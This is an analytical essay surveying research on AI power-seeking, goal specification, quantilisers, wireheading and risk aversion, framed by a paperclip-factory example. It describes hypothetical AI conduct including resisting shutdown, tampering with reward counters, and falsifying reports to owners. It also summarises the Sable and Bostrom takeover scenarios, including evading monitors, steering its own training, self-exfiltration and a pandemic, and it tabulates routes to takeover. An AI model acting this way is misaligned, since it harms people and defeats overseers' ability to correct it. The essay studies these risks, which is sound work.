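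These conditions show only that the AI takes something. To show how much it might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which destroys the bit and releases a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which contains three 0s, and the town also has three bits. If it leaves the town alone, it can burn one of its own bits to change another, and it finishes with a single 1. If it burns all three of the town's bits, it uses the energy to change all of its own and finishes with three 1s. An agent that also wants 1s in the town might still burn all the town's bits if it cares about them only slightly. If it cares more, it sets many of them to 1 and burns the rest. In both cases, it leaves at most one of the town's bits at 0, whatever the residents want.

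In this model, a better source of steel elsewhere isn't enough to protect the town. The model therefore doesn't support the view, which some people hold, that a powerful AI would leave Earth alone because space has far more resources. The AI leaves the town's steel alone only if it would lose more than it gained by taking it, or if it cares enough about the town. Trade doesn't protect the town reliably either, because the AI trades only when trading brings in more than force would. Gans's AI faces a similar choice in the jungle economy.

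None of these proofs involves self-improvement, which is difficult to fit into the model because the agent is outside the universe and already knows the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing extra computing power with an agent that can act only once every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources, but they admit that this is crude.

### From useful to catastrophic

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the theorems do little to show that AI will bring disaster. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), he separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will probably pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Only the third would support the fear of a takeover, and it doesn't follow from the other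 two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Turner and colleagues only conjecture the last step, that agents which care almost equally about all future times will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. An agent could seek power in their sense for a benign goal, such as saving whales.

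The model with regions comes closer, since its agent does take things from others. But the result depends on how much the agent cares about them, and Thorstad objects that such models assume too little moral motivation. He argues that an AI clever enough to defeat humanity should also be able to understand why doing so would be wrong. But an agent can understand a reason without acting on it, and a paperclip maximiser by definition acts only on what leads to paperclips. His objection therefore applies much more to whether anybody will build such an agent than to what it would do.

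In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also rejects the idea that designers pick goals as if at random. He gives the example of a man who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber. Adding blackmail and murder as options produces many more bad sets of values, but it doesn't make the man any more likely to have had one of them. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Counting reward functions doesn't by itself show how hard.

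The count also depends on how we describe the options. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If shutting down the factory AI led to four such states instead of one, shutdown would be best for four assignments in every seven. If the AI is drawn to Dreamland, adding one would be an easy remedy for the danger. But the AI may see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and not be drawn to them, in which case the number of states doesn't predict what it will do.

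This is a serious problem for any attempt to get probabilities from the count. It doesn't affect Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument, in which the agent takes the steel because it leads to more clips. Having a thousand ways to count sheep wouldn't tempt a paperclip maximiser either, because they are all worth the same number of clips.

### If nobody knows the goal

In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires might be a random sample of all possible desires, but disputes that it would then probably seek everything on Bostrom's list. The agent he considers can care about anything, including how it reaches an outcome. For instance, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the world.

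Gallow proves that in a single decision, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three or more acts, however, it is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. A gamble mixes good and bad outcomes, so its expected utility is seldom extreme, and it is less often the best or the worst option than a certain outcome is. In his example, the agent has about a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of choosing each of three acts, although it is equally likely to prefer either act in any pair.

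If anything, this counts against self-improvement. Gallow thinks cognitive enhancement leaves more to chance, because an agent can't be sure what it will choose after it becomes cleverer. He finds no general bias towards enhancement, resources or survival.

Gallow does find a bias towards keeping one's present desires, at least in many simple decisions. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rational agents must preserve their goals. Like Turner and colleagues, Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose that each day for ten days an agent can take that day's prize or wait for the next one, and it knows all the prizes in advance. If its desires are random, it takes the first prize only if it likes it more than all the other nine, so on the first day it waits nine times in ten.

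But he shows that an option that leads to more choices needn't be safer. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is likely to play, despite a one-in-six chance of dying. An attempt to wipe out humanity might likewise leave more to chance, and a world without people might offer fewer choices.

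These results undermine predictions about an agent whose goal is unknown, but we know what a paperclip maximiser wants. If it can get more steel without giving up any clips, the steel can't make its best plan worse and may make it better. Gallow agrees that power with no side effects is never a disadvantage, but points out that more options can take longer to choose between and can provoke rivals. An optimal planner avoids the first problem because it needs no time or resources to think, but it still has to allow for rivals.

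### When power is worth seeking whatever the goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives the best reply to both philosophers. He agrees that the earlier theorems rely on narrow assumptions about rewards and environments, so he uses ordinary decision trees instead. His agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He concludes that the claim about power contains some truth, but that the options an agent might face cannot all be ranked by power or by any other convergent goal.

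The factory example shows why. An AI that can make clips, tacks or staples has more power than one that can make only clips or tacks, because it can do everything the other can and also make staples. But if one plan lets the AI choose between clips and tacks, and another lets it choose between staples and pins, nobody can say which plan it will prefer without knowing something about its goal.

Tarsney argues that predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Suppose the AI rates the best possible outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. It can accept a safe option or try to take control of everything, which brings the best outcome if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. With a 90 per cent chance of success, it will try unless it rates the safe option at 0.9 or more, and few goals would lead it to rate an ordinary option that highly if it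 could have anything at all instead. With a 10 per cent chance, it will try only if it rates the safe option below 0.1. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* likewise holds that a rational attempt at takeover needs a realistic chance of success, along with the right kind of planning ability, motives and incentives.

The utility function determines what counts as a realistic chance. An AI that values each clip equally, and could turn a whole planet into clips, would rate a factory with a million clips at almost 0 by comparison, so it would risk the factory even at very poor odds. An AI with the bounded utility function from earlier would risk the same factory only if it were almost certain to succeed.

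## How the wording of the paperclip goal changes the agent's plans

Two agents with identical factories and the same information can disagree about whether to improve themselves if one wants as many clips as possible and the other wants only a million. Suppose each factory makes 1,000 clips a day and has 1,000 days left. An agent that carries on unchanged has a 0.99 probability of making one million clips; otherwise, an early accident leaves it with none. It can instead stop production for 100 days to rewrite itself. The rewrite has a 0.6 probability of success, in which case output doubles for the remaining 900 days and the agent makes 1.8 million clips. If the rewrite fails, it scrambles the agent's goal and the agent makes no clips.

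### The same gamble under different goals

An agent that values every clip equally expects 990,000 clips if it carries on and 1,080,000 if it rewrites itself, so it chooses the rewrite. An agent whose goal is to make at least one million clips, with a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, declines the rewrite. Its expected utility is 0.99 if it carries on and only 0.60 if it rewrites itself, because the extra 800,000 clips that the rewrite could produce add no utility.

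An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of clips also declines, although it always prefers more clips to fewer. The first million clips give it a utility of 1,000, and the next 800,000 add only about 342.

| Goal | Value of carrying on | Value of the rewrite | Chance of success the rewrite would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many clips as possible | 990,000 | 1,080,000 | Above 55% |
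| Square root of clips | 990 | 805 | Above 74% |
| At least one million | 0.99 | 0.60 | Above 99% |
| At least 1.5 million | 0 | 0.60 | Any |

A target of 1.5 million reverses the decision because the agent can't reach it without the rewrite. If the rewrite had only a 10 per cent chance of working, the agent that wants as many clips as possible would refuse it, but the agent with this target would still go ahead. A limited goal that is just out of reach can therefore give an agent more reason to improve itself than an open-ended goal.

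The square-root agent might prefer to try the rewrite on a small scale. If it can hand a quarter of the factory to a rewritten copy of itself, and the two parts succeed or fail independently, its expected utility is about 998, slightly better than carrying on. But if a failed copy could wreck the whole factory, this option would no longer be attractive.

An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of paperclips can still favour wild gambles, because the square root has no upper limit. A one-in-a-hundred chance of ten billion clips has an expected utility of 1,000, slightly more than that of a nearly certain million, so the agent would give up its nearly certain million for the gamble.

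### Which clips count

So far the agent has counted only the clips that its own factory makes. Suppose instead that it counts every clip in the world, and that ten billion already exist. The goal "at least one million clips exist" then leaves it almost nothing to do, but "exactly one million clips exist" requires it to destroy nearly all of them and stop everybody else from making more.

Counting the world's clips also removes most of the square-root agent's caution. A million clips more or fewer is a small change compared with ten billion, and the square-root function is almost a straight line over so small a range. The agent expects to gain about 4.95 units of utility from carrying on and 5.40 from the rewrite, so it now chooses the rewrite, as an agent that counts every clip equally does.

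The agent's plans also depend on whether clips have to last. If its goal is to maximise clips *ever made*, it can melt down finished clips and make new ones from the steel. It then needs energy more than fresh steel, and has no reason to guard finished clips. An agent whose goal is for clips to exist for as long as possible would keep its finished clips and guard them.

An agent that counts only the clips it makes itself has reason to avoid building a successor, as Salib argued, and for the same reason it won't hire another factory. It can still install faster chips, and it can rewrite its software if the goal treats the rewritten agent as the same one. It can also take its neighbours' steel, and it has more reason to do so than an agent that counts everybody's clips, which would leave the steel alone if the neighbours were using it well to make clips.

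### Targets and endless checking

A target limits the agent's utility, but the agent can always doubt whether it has reached the target. Bostrom made this objection using the example of an agent that wants 32 paperclips and keeps testing them. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter in his 2014 book, calls the result "infrastructure profusion", in which the agent turns most of the available resources into equipment for its task, at humanity's expense.

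Suppose the agent has made its million clips and is 99.9 per cent sure of it. It could seize a nearby town's computers and power supply to check every clip again and become 99.9999 per cent sure. This would raise its expected utility by only about 0.001, but its utility function gives no weight to the town, so even that gain is enough to justify the seizure.

The risk of a fight can stop an agent with a capped goal from seizing more towns. If each seizure carries a one-in-10,000 chance that the residents fight back and destroy the clips, the first is still worth it, because it reduces the chance of a mistake by about ten times the risk it adds. After that, the chance of a mistake is only one in a million. A second seizure would add a hundred times as much risk as it could remove, so the agent leaves the next town alone. A capped goal therefore makes an agent cautious if people can still hurt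 it, but does little to restrain a superintelligence that nobody can resist.

Endless checking doesn't have to involve self-improvement. If an agent is already 99.9 per cent sure of success, rewriting its own code in a way that fails four times in ten would make success less likely, but building separate inspection machines is fairly safe. Backups also help. If each of two independent factories has a 99 per cent chance of making a million clips, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

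Backup factories and spare clips are a problem for an agent that wants *exactly* one million paperclips, because either could take the total over a million. If one clip in a thousand is faulty, an agent that wants at least a million can make 1,002,000 and be practically certain of having enough good ones. An agent with an exact target has to find and replace each faulty clip, so it needs better inspection. It also has to make sure that nobody restarts the machine, so its plan includes stopping production and perhaps dismantling the factory.

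If the agent wants a million clips in each of the next 100 years, rather than in just one, a fight that ends production would lose it a century of success. It wouldn't accept even a one-in-100,000 risk of such a fight to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of missing this year's target. But it also has more reason to deal with anyone who might close the factory, because it has a hundred years of production to protect.

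### Deadlines and discounting

Suppose it is Monday morning and the agent wants as many clips as possible by Friday evening. It can make 5,000 as it is, but would have none by then if it started rewriting itself and the rewrite took 100 days. It gains from anything that increases output within five days, such as hiring another factory or taking steel from the yard next door.

The agent also ignores problems that arise after Friday. It can run its machines until they break, or sign contracts it can't honour. It has a reason to resist if its owners plan to switch it off on Wednesday, but not if they plan to do so on Saturday.

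Giving the agent a target with a deadline removes its reason to check its work for ever. If its goal is to make a million clips by Friday, no inspection on Saturday can change whether it succeeded. "Make a million clips as soon as possible" doesn't work as well. The agent will avoid slow improvements at first, but once it seems to have finished, it can still keep checking.

Discounting reduces the weight of later clips gradually. With a daily discount factor γ and no end date, carrying on is worth 1,000 / (1 − γ). Stopping for 100 days and then making 2,000 clips a day is worth γ¹⁰⁰ × 2,000 / (1 − γ). If the improvement is certain to work, the agent should make it when

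2γ¹⁰⁰ > 1, or γ > about 0.993.

At this break-even rate, a clip loses half its value every 100 days, and one made a year from now is worth only 8 per cent of one made today. Few people are that impatient. An agent that discounted clips by 5 per cent a year would stop making them for 100 days even if this raised its later output by only 1.5 per cent. Discounting therefore discourages long projects only if it is very steep.

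Discounting does not necessarily end expansion either. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence deciding whether to send out another space probe 100 million years from now. Discounted to today, the resources the probe would collect and the resources needed to send it are both worth almost nothing. If sending a probe means making 10 fewer clips, and 100 days later the probe brings back enough steel for 50, an agent with a daily discount factor of 0.99 values the return at about 18 clips on launch day. It sends the probe whether launch day is tomorrow or in a thousand years. At a discount factor of 0.98, the return is worth fewer than 7 clips, so the agent never sends one.

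Developers can also try to limit an agent's planning horizon through training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes myopic training, in which nothing that happens after a set time affects how the agent learns, so it has no incentive to develop longer schemes. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with feedback from an overseer, prevented AI agents from cheating over several steps. The agent's utility function doesn't need to discount future clips, because training never rewards the agent for waiting.

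### Agents that settle for good enough

All these agents look for the best plan, whereas a satisficer accepts any plan that meets its standard. If the standard is 900,000 expected clips, it could either carry on or rewrite itself. If the standard is one million, it chooses the rewrite, because carrying on yields only 990,000. The agent that wanted to make at least one million clips had a similar-sounding goal but declined the rewrite, because its goal concerned the chance of reaching one million rather than the average number of clips.

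Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer is likely to be as dangerous as a maximiser if it can improve itself. Let *U* be the utility function that both agents use. He starts from this inequality:

expected *U* if a maximiser of *U* exists ≥ expected *U* if a satisficer of *U* exists.

Unlike a satisficer, a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility. So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its standard, it can also meet that standard by turning itself into a maximiser. This might be easier than following the original plan if that plan is complicated and the agent is good at rewriting itself.

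In one example from the discussion of his post, a satisficer needs to change itself to meet its target. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 clips, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and so expects nine. She can therefore meet her target by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

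Sally could also decide at the start to refuse the nine clips. Armstrong accepts that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies in this way would not need to rewrite itself, but points out that it would already be acting like a maximiser in this game. This is because only the best strategy meets her standard. If the prizes were 12 and 13 clips instead of nine and ten, accepting the first offer would give her an expected ten clips, and she could remain a satisficer.

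Armstrong shows that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable plan for a satisficer, which is a weaker claim than his title suggests. A satisficer that has already found another acceptable plan has no reason to keep looking. The danger is greatest when the satisficer can easily find a way to rewrite itself as a maximiser, and ordinary plans are hard to find or not good enough. Armstrong makes an exception for worlds where others punish agents for being maximisers. He also allows that designers could ban the change, though they would have to word the ban extremely well. A satisficer that can't modify itself could still build a maximiser to do its work, and the maximiser might continue long after the satisficer's target was met.

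An agent that wants an expected nine clips would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ clips, because that averages ten. If the limit applies to each outcome instead, so that none can score more than 9 however many clips it contains, that gamble is almost worthless and the agent would much rather make nine clips. The agent would be foolish to hand control to a maximiser that counts every clip, since that maximiser would take the gamble. However, an agent with this capped score is itself a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, so it has the checking problem again.

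One might also require a satisficer to keep its expected utility above the standard for ever. According to a reply in the same discussion, it could then blind itself or switch itself off on reaching the standard, because it would never receive news that lowered its expected utility. Stopping is safe for everyone else but of little use to the factory's owners.

### Quantilisers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor designed the "quantiliser", an agent that settles for good enough but has less reason to create a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains how it works. The quantiliser starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share *q* of the distribution. A 0.1-quantiliser picks from the top 10 per cent.

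Suppose that human managers would rewrite their planning software in one case out of 20, and that these rewrites all rank in the top 10 per cent. The rewrites then make up half of that top tenth, so a 0.1-quantiliser rewrites the software half the time. With *q* set to 1, it would imitate the managers exactly, and a smaller *q* would bring it closer to a maximiser.

A *q*-quantiliser makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If the base distribution is what managers would do, and they would seize the town's steel once in a million cases, a 0.1-quantiliser does so at most once in 100,000, however many clips it would gain. A maximiser would do it every time if it were the best plan. Taylor also proves that the expected harm from using a 0.1-quantiliser is at most ten times that from using the base distribution, even if the utility function leaves the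 harm out. No strategy that stays within this limit has a higher expected utility.

This also addresses the worry about delegation. Building a maximiser may be an excellent way to get good results, but human managers hardly ever do it, so the quantiliser hardly ever does either. *When to use quantilization* explains that human behaviour might be a reasonable guide because people who write down a goal shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves, though they may forget other possible failures.

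The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If managers routinely ask AI systems to improve other AI systems, this counts as normal behaviour for a quantiliser. Where people often make ruinous decisions, a limit of ten times the usual harm may be far too high.

Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten steps, and a manager would take each of them on one day in ten. Managers would take all ten steps about once in ten billion tries. If each step ranks highest on its day, a 0.1-quantiliser that chooses afresh each day takes all ten. The guarantee still holds for each day, but over ten days the limit of ten grows to ten billion. Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

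A quantiliser gives up useful plans along with the dangerous ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects agents that optimise less strongly to perform much worse, and doubts that the extra safety is worth the lost performance. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* objects that quantilisers still depend on a utility function, which may be badly wrong, and calls for designs that don't use one.

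### When the goal is the number on the counter

Suppose the agent's utility is the number shown on a factory counter that records each clip. Making a clip adds one to that number, but reprogramming the counter could add millions in a second.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this kind of signal tampering with an imaginary device they call a delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change it. They asked what four ideal learners, modelled on AIXI, would do:

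- An agent that maximises reward sets its reward to the highest possible value.
- An agent with a goal that it checks by observation feeds itself the observations that would satisfy the goal.
- An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly gives itself a sequence that is easy to predict.
- An agent that wants to learn about the world avoids constant use of the box, because its own program can't teach it much.

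The reward-maximising agent doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and it expects an average of *r* from honest work, it will use the box, at the latest, once it thinks the probability that there is one is above

1 / (2 − *r*).

For a factory that runs at 60 per cent of capacity, *r* is 0.6 and the threshold is about 71 per cent. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that honest work would earn the full reward if there were no box.

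An agent with a perfect score may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau then let the outside world change the agent's program, and argue that the reward-maximising agent would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Once the box gives the agent the highest reward at every step, the agent can lose reward only by being replaced. The box can alter the reward and leave the agent's other observations unchanged, so the agent needn't be blind to the outside world.

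They argue this for a special case in which the agent already knows its world, and the only program that could replace it always takes the same action and gets no reward. They suggest the conclusion holds more generally. The special case doesn't show how the agent would treat an improved version of itself. An agent that valued only its exact original code would refuse to rewrite that code, though it could still build better defences around it.

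Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that tampering could lead an advanced agent to take everything. Cohen and Hutter explain the reasoning in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and gets it as a reward. The argument has four steps:

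1. The agent's experience fits two explanations of its reward. The reward might match the number on the box or the number that the camera sees.
2. The agent can test this cheaply by putting a piece of paper with another number on it in front of the camera.
3. The reward matches the paper, so the agent concludes that what matters is the number that the camera sees.
4. It makes the camera see a 1 and then uses all the energy it can get to keep it that way, for example by protecting the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people.

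Protecting its counter can lead the paperclip agent to leave no energy for humans. Suppose the agent has set the counter to the maximum, and each day there is a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody resets it. The agent has about a 37 per cent chance of keeping the number there for 1,000 days. If locking everyone out of the factory cut the daily risk to one in 10,000, that chance would rise to about 90 per cent. More guards and thicker walls would raise it further, much as more inspections did for the agent with a target.

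The argument requires an agent that doesn't start with a firm belief that the box is what matters, is willing to experiment, plans over a long period, and can defeat humans in a contest for resources. It doesn't require self-improvement, though an agent that is too weak to win might improve itself first.

The wording also matters when the goal is about the number on a counter. If the agent wants to maximise the highest number the counter ever displays, it has little left to protect after reaching the maximum once. If it wants the number to be high at noon on Friday, it will guard the counter until then. It has a reason to build permanent defences only if it wants the number to stay high indefinitely.

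A goal about the clips themselves avoids the problem in principle. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that an agent calculate utility from its model of the world instead of from its observations. An accurate model would predict that tampering with the counter produces no extra clips. An agent with an inaccurate model might still tamper, and it may make other dangerous mistakes, such as shooting itself with a pistol it mistakes for a hair dryer. An agent that wants real clips has no reason to deceive itself, but it might still falsify the number that its owners see, to stop them from closing the factory.

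### Agents that dislike risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes shaping AIs' utility functions to make takeover less attractive. The AIs would be trained to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. An AI that valued every dollar equally would take the gamble, because it is worth $50 on average.

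Thornley illustrates the idea with AIs that have ended up wanting to make paperclips. If they start making them openly, humans will modify them or switch them off. The AIs therefore have almost nothing to lose by rebelling, even if they will probably fail. The proposal is to give them something to lose by promising to pay them if they cooperate.

How much humans would have to offer the AI depends heavily on its utility function. Suppose it has an even chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If it values every clip equally, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe, and *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that it might not believe such a large promise. If its utility is the square root of the number of clips, it would still want more than a quarter. But under the bounded function from earlier, where *n* clips score *n* / (*n* + 1,000), slightly more than 1,000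 clips would be enough. Even with a 90 per cent chance of success, it would accept a little over 9,000.

The proposal therefore requires much stronger risk aversion than a square-root utility function provides, and an AI that believes humans will keep their promise. If the AI expects to be switched off whatever it does, it has no safe option, and even a very risk-averse AI prefers a small chance of success to none.

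It also matters whether the AI can secure some of its gains before something goes wrong, which Thornley calls banking. An AI that wants to maximise clips created can bank some by making them now, and one that wants clips to exist in the year 3000 could launch them into space. In one of Thornley's cases, an AI that gives humans honest advice faces a 99 per cent chance of disaster for its own goals, against 50 per cent if it rebels. But a disaster is less bad if the AI has already banked some clips. If it has more than a 49.5 per cent chance of banking some first, its chance of losing everything by being honest falls below 50 per cent, and honesty becomes the better choice.

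A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that such training would also prevent an AI from using up the world's resources checking that it had finished a task. Disliking risk wouldn't prevent this by itself, since every check slightly reduces the risk that the task is unfinished. It would help only if the AI also valued the resources it used.

Unlike a quantiliser, a risk-averse AI can still maximise expected utility. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter calls training a quantiliser an open problem. Training an AI to dislike risk may not be easy either. Critics doubt that a preference learned with current methods would survive in a superintelligence. A defender of the proposal is also unsure, but thinks the chance of success is high enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The defender also expects the training to work better on weaker AIs, which could then help to align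 stronger ones.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tested the idea with three controls and twelve "constitutions", documents that describe the character an AI should have. As a side effect of the training, the AIs showed a greater preference for short-term reward. The paper warns against relying on risk aversion for safety until researchers understand this connection. An AI that cared more about its next reward might be less interested in a long campaign to take over the world, but more tempted to tamper with its score.

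### The goals side by side

The same plan can be the best choice under one goal and useless under another. The table assumes that a plan's side effects on people matter to the agent only if they affect its own success.

| Goal | Plans that gain | Plans that lose |
|---|---|---|
| All clips ever made | Improving, copying, delegating or seizing resources, whenever the expected number of clips rises | Stopping; tampering with its own counter |
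| Clips this agent makes itself | Improving while remaining the same agent; seizing resources | Delegating; building rivals or successors; stopping |
| At least one million | Backup copies; delegating; safe seizures that allow more checking; improving if the target is otherwise out of reach | Risky improvement once the target is within reach |
| Exactly one million | Better inspection; stopping production at the target | Spare clips; copies that might exceed the target |
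| Clips by Friday | Hiring help and seizing whatever is useful within days | Slow improvement; any investment that pays off later |
| Future clips discounted | Quick improvement and quick seizures | Slow improvement, if discounting is steep |
| Square root of clips | Small trials of an improvement; independent copies; safe trade | All-or-nothing improvement or takeover, unless the prize is enormous |
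| Number on the counter | Tampering, then seizing resources to guard the counter if the number must stay high | Making clips once tampering is possible; stopping before the counter is secure |
| Any plan that is good enough | Whatever the agent finds first that meets the standard, including early stopping or delegating to a maximiser | Only plans that fall below the standard |

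## Takeover scenarios with and without self-improvement

A goal can give an agent a reason to seize a town's steel without giving it the strength to do so. In the usual story, the agent gets that strength by improving itself, but it might become stronger than the town in other ways. Two well-known books put self-improvement and takeover in opposite orders. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI improves itself and then prepares to take over. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, the AI overpowers humanity before it can safely make itself much smarter.

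### Bostrom's four stages

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on takeover, lists four stages:

1. Pre-criticality. Researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes more and more useful in improving itself.
2. Recursive self-improvement. The seed AI now does most of the work of improving itself, and an intelligence explosion follows.
3. Covert preparation. The AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if it has to, escapes from human control.
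4. Overt implementation. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

Bostrom also names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and amplifying its own intelligence. By his definition, an AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area, so a program that merely hacks better than any one person doesn't qualify.

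Bostrom's AI reaches that standard through self-improvement, since an AI that is extraordinarily good at AI research can give itself the other five superpowers. But a member of the reading group pointed out that an AI could also get there by starting with a different superpower. An AI that was superb at persuasion could get human researchers to improve it, and one with plenty of money and ordinary social skills could probably hire them.

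### Sable takes power first

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company named Galvanic. Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable spends part of the night refining its methods of thinking, and its thoughts change so much that Galvanic's monitors no longer recognise the dangerous ones. It works out that it could achieve more if it escaped. Because Galvanic will use the night's work to train it further, Sable arranges its thoughts so that the training reinforces its plan. After Galvanic releases it to other companies, Sable steals a copy of itself and runs it in secret on 2,000 chips.

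Sable then tries to improve itself recursively and runs into the problem Salib describes. More training would change its goals, and it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand. So over the next five months it collects money, finds human helpers, influences lobbyists and sabotages rival AI companies. A competitor might still emerge from one of the military laboratories it can't reach, so Sable causes a pandemic, which kills a tenth of humanity within six months and leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medicine and labour. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, it understands its own workings well enough to write a cleverer version of itself with the same goals, and it rapidly becomes a superintelligence.

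Sable becomes dangerous before it can safely build a smarter version of itself. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, an essay defending *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares chose this order to show that their argument doesn't need an early intelligence explosion. They don't claim that a real AI would have to follow it. They write in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent that way. They preferred a slow story because a sudden leap would have seemed less believable.

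Sable also improves itself much of the time, in the broad sense. It finds better ways to think, steers its own training, runs copies, and replaces a smaller Galvanic model with one of its own design. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable builds a biomedical specialist, cleverer than itself in that field but "lobotomized so as to follow orders". Gans's paperclip AI leaves its power specialist switched off because it can't control it, whereas Sable can control its specialist and so gains a dangerous ability without handing over power. The only kind of improvement Sable puts off for three years is a recursive redesign of its whole mind.

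### Enough ability to do harm

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala (2018) argues that people worry about superintelligence because it would include the abilities needed to take over the world. An AI with only those "crucial capabilities" would be just as dangerous, he argues, however poor it was at everything else. His candidates include social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good the AI would have to be at these depends on the world's defences. Sometimes human intelligence is enough, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

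Sotala also lowers the amount of power required. Bostrom's AI seeks a decisive strategic advantage, enough power for complete world domination. Sotala adds a *major* strategic advantage, which is enough to threaten a catastrophe with ten million deaths or more. An AI could kill that many people in a failed attempt to take over. The disaster might weaken governments and other institutions so much that the next uncontrolled AI did even more damage.

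He calls the analysis disjunctive because any one of several paths would be enough for a catastrophe. If five independent paths each have a 5 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does so is about 23 per cent. But additional paths raise the danger much less when one defence blocks most of them. For instance, if all five require the AI to hide its intentions, people who can reliably read its intentions can block all five.

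The main routes in these scenarios need different abilities and face different obstacles:

| Route | What the AI must be able to do | What could stop it | Whether self-improvement would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Work that people will pay for, or trade better than others | Identity checks, competitors, closed markets | Yes, and money can also pay for improvement |
| Persuading or hiring people | Win trust, or pay wages | Suspicion, informers, decisions that need several people's approval | Somewhat, though speed and volume already help |
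| Running many copies | Get hold of its own program and of computers to run it | Security around the program, limits on computers | Not essential, because copies add capacity by themselves |
| Using other AIs | Direct them, deceive them or build obedient ones | AIs that report it or have other goals | Yes, if it makes other AIs easier to control |
| Acquiring hardware | Pay for chips or get access to other people's | Monitoring of chips and data centres | Yes, since better software needs fewer chips |
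| Gaining political influence | Be useful to powerful people | Rival advisers, courts, elections | With the advice, less so with the trust |
| Trading or cooperating | Offer something that others want | People who refuse to give up control | Yes, though its makers may do the improving |
| Waiting | Stay undetected and keep its goal | Retraining, replacement, rival AIs | Waiting allows time for it |

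### Money and hardware

The reading group discussed an AI that acquired a large share of the world's wealth by trading. One member thought people would close the stock markets permanently, or require buyers to sign on paper at the trading floor, rather than tolerate such dominance. This objection is strong when the AI's gains are obvious. An AI that earned only as much as an ordinary company would not cause the same alarm, but its money alone would give it no more power than an ordinary company has.

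Another member worried more about an AI running a shipping business than about a trading AI, because the shipping AI would know how to act on the physical world. A third noted that a successful trading AI could grow by hiring labour instead of doing all the work itself.

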